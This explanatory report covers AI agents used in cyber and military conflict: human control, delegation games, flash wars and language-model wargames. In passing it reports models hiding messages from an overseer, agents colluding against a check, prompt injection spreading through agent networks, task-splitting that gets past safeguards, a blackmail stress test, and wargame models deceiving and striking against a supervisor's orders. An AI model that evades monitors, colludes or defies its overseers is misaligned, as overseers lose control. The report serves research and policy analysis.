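# AI agents as weapons: what happens when people set them on each other and let them act

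## What it means to let an AI agent act in a conflict

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. States, soldiers and criminals now use agents against other people. Some agents are used to break into computer networks, and armed forces use agents to sort intelligence and draft plans. The people using them still make many of the decisions in some cases and few in others, and most of the argument about the danger depends on how much those people decide.

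Suppose two hackers want to break into the same company's network. The first asks a chatbot how similar companies usually set up their systems, then types every command personally. The second gives a group of agents the company's name and comes back in the morning for whatever they have collected. Both use AI to commit much the same crime, but in the second case no person chose most of the individual steps, and the hacker may not be able to tell afterwards what the agents did.

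Hackers may be moving from asking AI for advice to letting it act for them. In a June 2026 report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over roughly the preceding year. It found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their attacks. This is only indirect evidence of delegation, because an attacker can also ask for advice at a late stage.

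### Agents, latitude and orchestration

*Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, uses holiday planning to explain how an agent differs from a generative tool. The tool suggests the best time to visit Italy, while the agent books the flights, reserves the hotel and changes the itinerary when something goes wrong.

The mechanism is fairly simple. Ordinary software hands the language model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes out a next step, the software runs it and feeds the result back, and the model writes another step, until it reaches the goal or something stops it. Robots work in a similar cycle, which the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) describes as "sense-think-act". (The ICRC is the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian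 organisation that promotes the laws of war.)

Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, distinguish autonomy from agency, which people often confuse. Autonomy is the power to act and decide independently. Agency is the degree to which a system can adapt to reach a goal in a complex environment with little supervision. It grows with the complexity of the environment and the goal, and with the system's independence in carrying out the work and its ability to adapt. By these definitions, an old program that trades shares by fixed rules can have autonomy but hardly any agency. People still set the broad goals of current agents and delegate to them. Rickli and Knappe also warn that many products sold as agents are relabelled chatbots, so the word "agent" in a press release or procurement document is weak evidence that a product is one.

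Latitude is the range of actions an agent may take without asking a person first. A user sets it by deciding which machines the agent may access, which tools it may use, how long it may run and which steps need approval. Latitude is separate from ability. A very capable model has almost no latitude if it must stop for approval before every command. A landmine can do only one thing, but it does so without anyone's approval. Armed forces have mostly kept the latitude of their autonomous weapons narrow. The ICRC found that, as of 2019, they used these weapons mainly to protect ships, bases and territory from incoming projectiles, against objects and vehicles only, in places with few civilians, and for limited periods.

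Orchestration means splitting an operation into tasks, giving them to several agents and combining the results. One agent's output becomes the next one's input, and in larger systems another agent may supervise the rest. This makes it harder to tell how much latitude the user has given, because an agent that assigns tasks can also pass on its permissions. The user may have approved those permissions for the first agent without considering what the fourth would do with them.

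### Where the person stands

The usual vocabulary for human control comes from the debate on weapons. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), takes it from the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz. With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval before each critical action. With a human on the loop, it acts while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, no person can observe and correct it in time. A supervisor who sees an error but has no time to act on it is therefore, in effect, out of the loop.

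Some countries place sentry guns at their borders that pick out human targets by themselves but, according to the ICRC, need a person to verify the target and authorise fire. This arrangement is known as having a human in the loop. A hostile operation can work the same way. eSecurity Planet's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* reports that agents in the espionage campaign known as GTG-1002 passed their findings to a person at key decision points.

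The standard military example of a human on the loop is the close-in weapon system, a rapid-firing gun that shoots at missiles in their last seconds of flight while an operator stands ready to cancel. A criminal counterpart would be an extortionist who lets agents spread through a victim's network, follows a running log of their actions and can halt them. A soldier who lays a landmine is out of the loop from that moment, and so is a hacker who leaves an agent running overnight and comes back in the morning. Criminals had a similar tool long before language models: the computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine without anyone choosing the next victim.

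These positions apply to individual actions more than to whole systems. An armed drone may fly and navigate by itself while a person controls its weapons, and a hacker may let agents explore a network freely but insist on approving any theft of data. Asking whether a human was in the loop is therefore incomplete without specifying the action.

Supervision from on the loop is also difficult. According to the ICRC, the operator needs a continuous understanding of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working means of doing so, such as a communication link. Even then, people tend to trust the machine too much (automation bias), and suddenly taking over can be more dangerous than letting the system continue, since an aircraft, for example, cannot stop in mid-air.

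Military terms for human control are also harder to apply to criminals. A soldier in the loop has legal duties towards the people on the other side and is kept there partly to protect them, whereas a criminal in the loop is checking that the theft goes well. More human control may make the criminal operation more careful, but it doesn't help the victim.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

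The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) and several states define an autonomous weapon system as one that, after a person has activated it, selects one or more targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Its sensors register heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes when the reading matches a general "target profile", so the user does not know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The definition covers mines, close-in weapon systems and certain loitering munitions, which circle an area until they detect a target. None of these needs AI, so most existing autonomous weapons are not AI agents in the sense above.

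A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, assessments or options for a person to judge. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) distinguish autonomous weapons, which carry out targeting decisions that people made earlier in general terms, from decision support, which helps a person make a particular decision. Autonomous weapons are used while forces carry out a mission. Decision support can also be used earlier, when staff draw up target lists, and later, when they assess the damage.

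If an autonomous weapon classifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, a person must believe the classification and act on it before an attack happens, and any protection the system offers comes from that extra step.

Some weapon systems count as autonomous only in certain modes. In manual mode, the operator of the US Patriot air-defence missile system decides whether to fire at the target the system has selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend as much on its configuration and orders as on the machine itself.

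Time pressure can make a weapon that requires human approval work much like an autonomous one. When a Patriot system accidentally shot down a British Tornado jet during the Iraq war, ARI recounts, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. That is enough time to press a button, but hardly enough to look for a second source, ask a colleague or consider whether the radar is wrong. A human is still formally involved, but a false identification leads to a strike almost as directly as it would with an autonomous weapon. Opinio Juris' *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024) cites accounts of Israeli personnel who appeared to "rubber stamp" targets within seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army site, describes a commander who must answer for AI recommendations with ninety seconds to decide, which is still too little time to audit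 how the software arrived at them.

ARI wants US law to guarantee operators at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for urgent defence. It argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. Its evidence includes a laboratory study of car drivers, so these figures may not apply to an operator judging a doubtful radar track. The proposal is also in tension with ARI's own view that manual and automatic modes are effectively the same at ten seconds or less. ARI concedes that having enough time is only a precondition, and that operators also need training and a usable interface.

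More time would not remove the problem entirely. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* observes that by the time a person authorises force, the system has already framed the decision by choosing which targets the person sees and in what order. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, argues for similar reasons that having a human authoriser may not be a sufficient safeguard. It is hard to tell from outside whether an approval reflects real judgement. A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything an accurate system proposed. An armed force could learn more by inserting known errors into the queue and measuring how often reviewers catch them.

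It can also be unclear whether a weapon counts as autonomous when a person picks its target. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes the Bumblebee, a drone in use in Ukraine that completes its attack independently once a person has picked the target. It seems to fall outside the ICRC's definition, which does not count "locking on" to a pre-defined target as the relevant kind of autonomy. Other definitions might well include it. States have not agreed on a definition, and US Directive 3000.09, which separates autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons, prohibits neither.

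Engineering doesn't supply a clear boundary either. Roboticists sometimes call a machine "automatic" if it repeats fixed actions, "automated" if it adjusts to feedback, and "autonomous" if it also does some analysis of its own. But systems that people once considered autonomous now count as automated, and the ICRC finds "no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems". ARI does draw a line, using "automated" only for software that follows fixed rules. It has a good reason: engineers can trace why such a program fired, whereas a trained model may fail without warning in conditions unlike its training data.

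But that difference is about how well people can predict the machine, not whether anyone can intervene. A landmine follows a very simple rule, but nobody can foresee who will step on it.

### Three routes to harm

An agent may do to a victim what its user wants, or it may do something its user did not want. Several agents may also interact and produce a result that none of their users wanted.

When a user intends harm, an agent that causes it is working properly, and making the agent more reliable makes the harm worse. The key question is how much the agent helps the attacker reach more victims or manage with less skill and fewer accomplices.

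Harm against the user's wishes can come from a fault, an unclear order, or an opponent who deceives the system. The cause can be ordinary, as in the second Patriot accident of the Iraq war. According to ARI, after a Patriot shot down a Tornado jet, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. A tactical director then ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, and that change of status automatically triggered an engagement. The director either did not know this would happen or did not remember it under pressure.

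Interacting agents may produce a bad result even if each one follows its orders. The ICRC lists unforeseen interactions with other weapon systems, including the enemy's, among the dangers of autonomous weapons in war. It adds that complex swarms may show emergent behaviour, patterns that arise from the group and that a commander could predict only as probabilities. Attacking and defending agents on the same network might do something similar, responding to each other faster than either side's staff can follow, and testing a single agent would probably not reveal this.

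Real cases can involve more than one route. If a thief orders agents to copy a hospital's files and they also delete its backups, the thief intended the copying but perhaps not the deletion. To tell whether the deletion was intended, an investigator needs to know what the thief ordered, and often only the thief has that record.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show that an outcome follows from assumptions about agents and their incentives, but not that real agents fit those assumptions. In a simulated war, researchers can rerun the same crisis many times and change one condition at a time, but they can only guess whether a model would act the same way with real missiles. Controlled tests measure what an agent can do in known conditions, such as on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence. Rickli and Knappe caution that it is unclear how far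 rapid progress on such benchmarks carries over into practice. A case report shows that something happened at least once, if one trusts the company or government that published it, but not how often it happens. Anthropic's 832 accounts, for example, are only those banned accounts that had enough detail to analyse. Field reports describe actual fighting, but they usually come from soldiers, officials and manufacturers who have a side, and they seldom include the machine's own logs. Surveys record what respondents believe or admit to, so they are better evidence of opinion than of secret or criminal practice. Legal documents establish what a state has permitted, forbidden or promised, but not whether anyone complies.

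## Theory: why agents set against each other may do what no one ordered

Suppose two rival states each use AI agents to break into the other's computer networks and to defend their own. In a 2025 essay, researchers at SIPRI describe how this could go wrong even if every agent pursues its assigned goal. The attacking agents might learn that more aggressive attacks get them further into a network, while the defending agents might learn that striking back protects a network better than blocking intruders. Each side's aggression then provokes more from the other, and unless people step in, the two states could end up trading damaging cyberattacks that neither government chose.

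The scenario is hypothetical, but it requires only a few assumptions about incentives and doesn't require any agent to malfunction. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can make those assumptions explicit.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures of groups of agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

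Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but fail to act together. In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars move right to let an ambulance pass, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. In simulated traffic the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. An armed force could have the same trouble if it combined agents from two suppliers or two allies. Rickli and Knappe note that such problems are already common in joint NATO exercises. Miscoordination should become rarer as agents get better at communicating, but it may persist where messages are too slow or use too many resources, and an enemy can cause both problems by jamming radio links.

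Conflict happens when agents with different goals reach an outcome that is not on the Pareto frontier, which means that at least one party could have done better without any other doing worse. This definition covers lawsuits, overfishing and almost any war, since the two sides in a war could have agreed on the same final border without the deaths. Making agents loyal does not prevent conflict, because an agent that serves its own government perfectly still serves only one side. Hammond and colleagues warn that more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse.

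Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Where two stations competed, adoption raised profit margins by 28%, which suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up. In a conflict, the main worry is probably that an armed force may use one agent to check another, and the two may cooperate, making the check worthless. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues cite, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. The researchers had told it to try, so the result doesn't show that it would do so unprompted.

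Whether behavior counts as collusion can also depend on who is judging. If two agents on opposing sides disobeyed orders and settled into sparing each other's hospitals, their commanders might call it collusion, but most other people would be glad.

### A delegation game

Two governments may both let their agents act freely even if both would prefer that neither did. A small game with made-up numbers shows why. Each side either keeps human approval for critical actions (H) or delegates those actions to its agents (D). Delegating makes a side faster, which gives it an advantage over a slower rival. In each cell below, the first number is side A's payoff and the second is side B's.

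| | B keeps approval (H) | B delegates (D) |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval (H)** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates (D)** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps approval, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by keeping approval. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by keeping approval. Delegating is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice. So both delegate and get 2, although each would get 3 if both kept approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual delegation is an equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. It is also a conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense, and it can arise without either side being reckless.

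Now suppose the agents can make mistakes. When both sides delegate, there is a probability *p* that their agents set off an accident, which lowers each side's payoff by *L*. Each side's expected payoff from mutual delegation is then 2 − *pL*. A side that returns to human approval while its rival delegates still gets 1, so mutual delegation remains an equilibrium as long as *pL* is less than 1. If *L* is 100, both sides will keep delegating at any *p* below 1%, risking a loss of 100 points for an advantage of only 1 point.

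When *p* rises above 1%, the game becomes Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. At 2%, for example, each side gets 0 if both delegate. Each side wants to delegate if the other keeps approval, and to keep approval if the other delegates. In each of the two stable outcomes, one side delegates and gets 4 while the other keeps approval and gets 1. If neither side can predict the other, there is also an equilibrium in which each delegates at random with probability 1/(*pL*). At 2% that probability is one half, so both delegate a quarter of the time. A risk large enough to frighten both governments therefore gives each a reason to delegate first and to make the decision hard to reverse, rather than making both keep human approval.

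Mutual approval becomes stable only if delegating alone is dangerous too. Let *c* be the expected loss from accidents to a side that delegates while its rival does not. That side gets 4 − *c*, so it does better to keep approval once *c* is greater than 1. With *L* at 100, this requires more than a 1% chance of an accident. The chance could well be that high, since an agent can misread a human pilot as easily as another agent. If delegating is at least as risky when the rival also delegates, approval is then the better choice whatever the rival does, and the dilemma disappears.

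That result assumes that a lone delegator's accidents hurt only the delegator. Suppose instead that they hurt both sides, lowering each side's payoff by 1.5 when one side delegates and by 2 when both do. If both sides keep approval, each gets 3, and a side that delegates alone gets 2.5, so mutual approval is stable. Mutual delegation is also stable, because a side whose rival delegates suffers from the accidents anyway, and it gets −0.5 if it keeps approval and 0 if it delegates too. The outcome then depends on whether each side trusts the other to keep approval.

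The game leaves out that real states meet repeatedly, can punish each other for delegating, and can give their agents more latitude for some actions than for others. In practice, nobody knows *p* either, so a government acts on its own estimate. If its suppliers put the risk at half a percent, it may delegate even though the true risk is three percent. The game shows only that sensible governments could end up delegating against their own interests.

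### How rare errors add up

Even reliable agents create a high risk of accidents if they have enough encounters. Suppose an agent makes a serious misjudgement in 0.1% of its encounters with the other side. If the encounters are independent, the chance that it gets through 1,000 of them without a serious error is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one. The chance of at least one is about 10% after 100 encounters and about 95% after 3,000. To keep the risk over 1,000 encounters below 1%, the agent could make a serious error only about once in 100,000 encounters. Rickli and Knappe argue, without the arithmetic, that even a success rate beyond what current agents achieve would leave rare mistakes in important cases.

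The 63% is the chance of an error, not of a war. Most errors probably come to nothing because the other side doesn't notice or a person on either side decides not to escalate. When both sides delegate to agents, fewer people are there to make that decision.

The calculation also assumes that each encounter is independent of the rest. Hammond and colleagues give a good reason to doubt this. Only a few organisations can afford to train the most capable models, so many agents that look different may run on the same model and share its flaws. If 1,000 agents share one flaw, and there is a 0.1% chance that conditions trigger it in all of them at once, the average number of errors is still one. The chance of any error falls from 63% to 0.1%, but if the flaw is triggered, all 1,000 agents err together.

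For an armed force, the second pattern may well be worse. Other systems can contradict a single agent that misreads a radar signal, but if they all misread it, they appear to confirm each other, and their response looks to the other side like a planned attack. A long record without errors is also weaker evidence of safety, because the conditions that trigger the shared error may not have occurred yet. An enemy has strong reason to look for those conditions, because once it finds an input that deceives one agent, it can use the same input on the others when it chooses.

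Similarity could have some benefits. Agents built on the same model may find it easier to predict each other. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. We would need experiments to find out whether language models act this way in a crisis.

### How errors spread, and how enemies plant them

Errors can also pass from one agent to the next. Hammond and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. A model reading the articles answered about 96% of factual questions about them correctly at the start, but fewer than 60% by the eighth rewrite. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer ones may well do better. But the same mechanism would apply in a headquarters where one agent summarises intelligence for another, which summarises it for a third. A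 "possible launcher" in the first report could become a "launcher" by the time a commander reads about it.

Hammond and colleagues call this a network effect: the behaviour of the whole depends on how its parts are connected.

An opponent can use the same connections on purpose. An agent that breaks into an enemy's network has to read what it finds there, so the enemy can plant text designed to pass for an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. Agents that work in groups are more exposed, because they tend to accept messages from each other. Rickli and Knappe cite a study in which researchers compromised every multi-agent system they tested by exploiting this trust. In a simulation that Hammond and colleagues describe, a single doctored image compromised a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps it needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size, so a network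 a thousand times larger would take far fewer than a thousand times as many steps.

Because it is hard to establish who controls an agent, a criminal group or a third state could make one country's agents appear to attack another's. If the victim's agents are allowed to retaliate without human approval, the third party would need to deceive only those agents to provoke a counterattack.

Models that are each safe alone may also be unsafe together, contrary to a common assumption about safeguards. In one study, single models asked to write code with deliberate security holes succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the researchers divided the work between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one without them, the pair succeeded 43% of the time. A person planned that division, but orchestration software could in principle do the same, and nobody could tell from any single model's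 refusal record that the combination was dangerous.

### Secrets and threats

In the delegation game, each side knows what the other stands to gain, but real opponents keep such things secret. Hammond and colleagues list this as an information asymmetry, and political scientists have long counted it among the causes of war. A state that demands more in a negotiation gets more if the other side gives in, but runs a greater risk of refusal. If it underestimates its opponent, it may demand too much, and the two may fight over something they would have settled had both known the facts. More intelligent agents won't necessarily solve this, because weak states still have an incentive to look strong, and strong ones may want to hide what they have.

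States can also hide how much freedom they give their AI agents, which is especially hard to check. An inspector can count missile silos, but an agent's freedom is a software setting that its owner can change minutes after the inspector leaves. A state that does require human approval for its agents' actions may therefore be unable to prove it. This matters most in the version of the game with two stable outcomes, where each side will hold back only if it believes the other is doing so.

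One answer to mistrust is commitment, which means binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or very damaging. Hammond and colleagues mention the theory that Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growing power and Russia had no credible way to promise restraint. A machine that reliably carried out promises of restraint could prevent some wars, but it could also carry out threats. Even its promises could help criminals, since a ransomware gang would earn more if a machine guaranteed that victims who paid would get their files back.

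Automated retaliation is the extreme case. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated its leaders. Such a system makes the threat of retaliation more believable by reducing people's ability to call it off, which also makes a false alarm more dangerous.

In the game of Chicken, the first side to delegate irreversibly, and to let the other side see it, gets a payoff of 4. Its rival's best response is then to keep human approval and accept 1. Both sides know this, so both have a reason to hurry. If they commit at about the same time, both end up delegating with an accident risk above 1%, which is the worst outcome for both. Some researchers call this a commitment race.

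### Flash wars and the flash crash

In 2011, two Amazon sellers used simple programs that each set the price of a biology textbook based partly on the other's price. The programs kept raising their prices in response to each other until the book was listed for about $24 million. Each program followed its rule correctly, but no one had chosen that price.

The analyst Paul Scharre has warned that something similar could happen between armed forces. In a "flash war", two sides' automated systems would respond to each other so quickly that a minor incident would turn into serious fighting before people could intervene. Wilson and Donnelly apply the term to cyber conflict in *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, a 2026 conference paper, but say that AI systems cannot yet wage fully autonomous cyber warfare against each other.

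Whether such a spiral grows or dies out depends on how strongly each side responds. If each side answers an attack with 90% of the force it has just received, almost nothing is left after fifty exchanges. If each answers with 110%, the fiftieth response is more than a hundred times as strong as the first attack. Speed alone doesn't cause the spiral, but it determines whether anyone has time to correct it. At one exchange a day, governments have seven weeks to notice the pattern and talk before the fiftieth, compared with less than a minute at one a second.

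The usual precedent is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the day before, with high-frequency trading programs buying and selling far faster than people can. SIPRI uses the crash as an example of interacting systems producing a catastrophe, but Hammond and colleagues point out that later studies concluded the trading programs only made the crash worse and did not cause it.

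War is more dangerous than the comparison suggests in at least one way. An exchange can stop all its traders at once, and in 2010 trading did halt temporarily, after which prices recovered. No one has the power to pause two hostile states, and deaths in a war can't be reversed.

In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. A share sale happens entirely inside computers, whereas an armoured brigade needs fuel, roads and several days. Selling into a falling market may protect a trader, but a state that escalates usually exposes itself to greater harm. Cyber conflict most closely resembles a market, since both attack and response can be software running on someone else's machine.

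Each state could install its own circuit breaker, a rule that its agents must stop and call a person once an exchange passes a certain level. Wilson and Donnelly recommend this, and SIPRI reports that AI companies already use something like it to monitor their own agents. But a breaker on one side stops only that side's agents. An enemy who learns the threshold can stay just below it, or trip the breaker deliberately before a larger attack. In the delegation game, a state whose breaker has tripped has gone back to human approval while its rival may still be delegating. Breakers that both sides had agreed on would be closer to those of a stock exchange, but they would again require each side to verify the other's software.

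According to a SIPRI essay, no framework requires or enables AI companies to test how their agents behave with those of other companies. The essay calls for neutral environments where they could run such tests. That might work for commercial products, but two hostile states are unlikely to lend each other their best cyber agents for a trial.

Deployed agents also might not learn aggression from each other, although the opening scenario assumes they would. Most language models don't change their parameters while they work, and adapt only to what they have read during the task. A spiral could still develop if people on each side kept replacing their less successful agents with more aggressive ones. Hammond and colleagues call this a selection pressure. The spiral would be slower than a flash war and easier for a government to notice, although a government that was losing might not want to stop.

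### What might hold a spiral back

Automated retaliation could prevent wars as well as start them, because a rival that believes retaliation is certain may never attack. Hammond and colleagues accept that the power to commit, used carefully, generally strengthens whoever has it. Researchers have also surveyed people on how they judge automated nuclear threats. But the same machine can misfire. To use invented numbers, a system that cuts the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from 2% to 1% adds more risk than it removes if it also brings a 1.5% chance of retaliation against an attack that never happened. A government would need to know both figures, and it can't measure either without waiting for a disaster.

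A stronger argument for using AI, at least for decision support, is that it could give leaders better information. Human leaders have misjudged many crises when they were tired, frightened or badly informed. An AI system could take in more reports, consider more possible outcomes and state its uncertainty more accurately. It could also monitor agreements or mediate between the two sides. Hammond and colleagues accept all this, provided the system is robust. But Rickli and Knappe cite research in which some language models were predisposed to escalate and to assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss. The political scientist Kenneth Payne tested more directly how such models behave as leaders in crisis games.

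In principle, agents might also prove things to each other that people cannot. A government could let a rival examine part of an agent's code, or use cryptography to prove one fact about the agent without revealing the rest. It can't open its leader's mind to inspection in the same way. Hammond and colleagues concede that this kind of mutual transparency has yet to find practical applications. It would be harder still between enemies, because a rival who examines the code for signs of peaceful intentions may also learn where to attack.

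Physical and political delays are perhaps the best reason to doubt that a flash war would become a large war. Missiles take minutes to arrive and fleets take days, and in many countries an order to mobilise passes through several offices. A government whose networks are under attack doesn't have to answer with bombs. Each step from the network to the battlefield gives someone a chance to refuse, and a single refusal can interrupt the escalation. Delays help less when the cyberattack itself does physical damage, for example by cutting off a city's electricity.

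It also helps only if people use the time. According to ARI, the operator of the Patriot that shot down a British jet had almost no time, but Hammond and colleagues write that the operators had one minute to override the system and chose to trust it.

A flash war therefore seems most plausible between cyber agents with broad freedom to retaliate, and among air-defence systems that have only seconds to react. Escalation to a ground war seems much less plausible unless governments also automate the decisions in between.

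### Harm that no single agent intended

Some harm may come from a group of agents more than from any of its members. Hammond and colleagues use the term "emergent agency" for abilities or goals that exist only at the level of the group. A termite colony builds a mound, though no single termite can build one or seems to have a plan for it. Similarly, agents that cannot do dangerous research separately might be able to do it together. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that this is the most speculative part of their catalogue. As of 2025, they knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had shown such agency.

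SIPRI is more confident, but its evidence is mixed. One of its examples is a stress test in which Anthropic's model Claude attempted blackmail. That test examined a single agent's behavior, so it provides little evidence of what happens when agents interact. A more relevant example is an experiment in which populations of language models developed shared social conventions without central coordination. It shows that a group can acquire habits nobody gave it, but not that those habits will be harmful.

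If a group of agents causes harm, it may be unclear whether anyone has committed a crime. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, calls an agent's behaviour deviant if it departs from what people expect of a properly working system, unlawful if it breaks a codified rule, and criminal if it falls under criminal law. Two shopping agents that push up prices together may be deviant without breaking any law.

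Campedelli then divides harm by agents into two classes by its source. "Maliciously aligned" systems do what criminals or states built them to do. Every agent may be malicious, with each handling one part of a fraud, or someone may have placed a single malicious agent in an otherwise ordinary network. In either case, responsibility can be traced to people fairly directly. In "unplanned emergent deviance", the designers meant no harm, but the agents' interactions produce it. This kind of harm is harder to predict and to blame on anyone. Investigators face what Campedelli calls a "two-layered black box", because both the inner workings of each agent and the interactions between agents are opaque.

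The division works well for fraud and accidental price-fixing, but less well when both sides have built their agents to do damage. Suppose two ransomware gangs' agents compete for control of a hospital network and, in doing so, shut down equipment that neither gang meant to touch. The case belongs partly to each class, because the designers were malicious but the harm was unplanned. A court might find it easier to blame the gangs for the shutdown than to blame the makers of two harmless programs that collided, because both gangs set out to commit a crime.

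## Experiments: language models in command of simulated wars

The delegation game left open how often agents make serious mistakes and how strongly they respond to an attack. To measure both without waiting for a real war, researchers put language models in charge of simulated states, start a crisis and record every move. The results differ widely, even for the same model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike in at least 93% of runs under every condition of one experiment, but recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers in another.

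The advice that language models give commanders is a more immediate worry than the prospect of models launching missiles. Nobody is seriously proposing to let them do that, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of that decision. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, imagine a staff officer at US European Command who gives a model the latest data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. If the model tends to recommend force, the list of options that reaches the commander will be skewed towards force too. Armed forces already use language models, reportedly including in the Iran war.

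### The first wargames

Much of the later work responds to an experiment that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. In their wargame, a single language model played eight "nation agents", each with its own history and goals. On each of 14 simulated days, every agent picked from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. A language model then described the consequences, which the agents read before choosing again. The researchers tested five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in three opening situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. They scored each action from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for nuclear escalation.

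According to Elbaum and Panter, every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over the two weeks, and the jumps in escalation followed no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), escalated most. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

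In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and human national-security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) quotes their finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend heavily on the details of the scenario. The comparison with humans is valuable because the larger experiments since then have had no human players, so they can show that one model escalates more than another, but not whether either escalates more than a general would.

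Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues found similar problems in 12 newer models in 2025. Some models deceived others without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Stronger reasoning did not reduce the problem. Other researchers changed the experiment by setting different models against each other or asking the same question many times.

### Payne's nuclear crisis game

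In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had more nuclear warheads and better technology, while State Beta had a much larger army and a leader known for taking risks.

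Each turn had three steps. A model first assessed the situation, its rival and its own judgement. It then forecast the rival's next move. Finally, it chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides acted simultaneously, so neither could see the other's move first.

The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options, which Payne adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. He gave each option a value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions. At 125 a state announces that it is considering nuclear weapons, at 450 it fires one at a military target, and at 850 it threatens the enemy's major cities. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead in territory won the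 game outright.

The program also simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear rung, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing that choice with an action one to three rungs higher. The program disclosed the accident only to the side that had it.

The table shows how often each model reached four levels. Each model has 14 results, because a game against a copy counts twice.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or higher) | Tactical use (450 or higher) | Strategic threat (850 or higher) | Strategic nuclear war (1000) |
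|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In 95% of games, at least one side reached the rung at 450. This is an upper limit on the rate of tactical nuclear use, though Payne treats it as the rate itself. The rungs at 850 and 950 are threats, and a model that jumped straight to one of them counts as having passed 450 without firing anything.

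In the last column, GPT-5.2's 14% represents two games in which accidents, not its own choices, led to all-out war. In one, it chose a final nuclear warning (950), and an accident moved it up one rung. In the other, it chose several tactical strikes (725), and an accident moved it up three rungs, the most the rules allowed. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but he makes clear in the main text that accidents caused both. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which both sides had been told that whoever struck first would probably survive.

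GPT-5.2 had described its tactical strikes as "strictly limited" to military targets. The result was harm against the user's wishes, but the model had chosen a rung so high that a single accident could lead to all-out war. Under these rules, a model that stopped at conventional war would have had no accidents.

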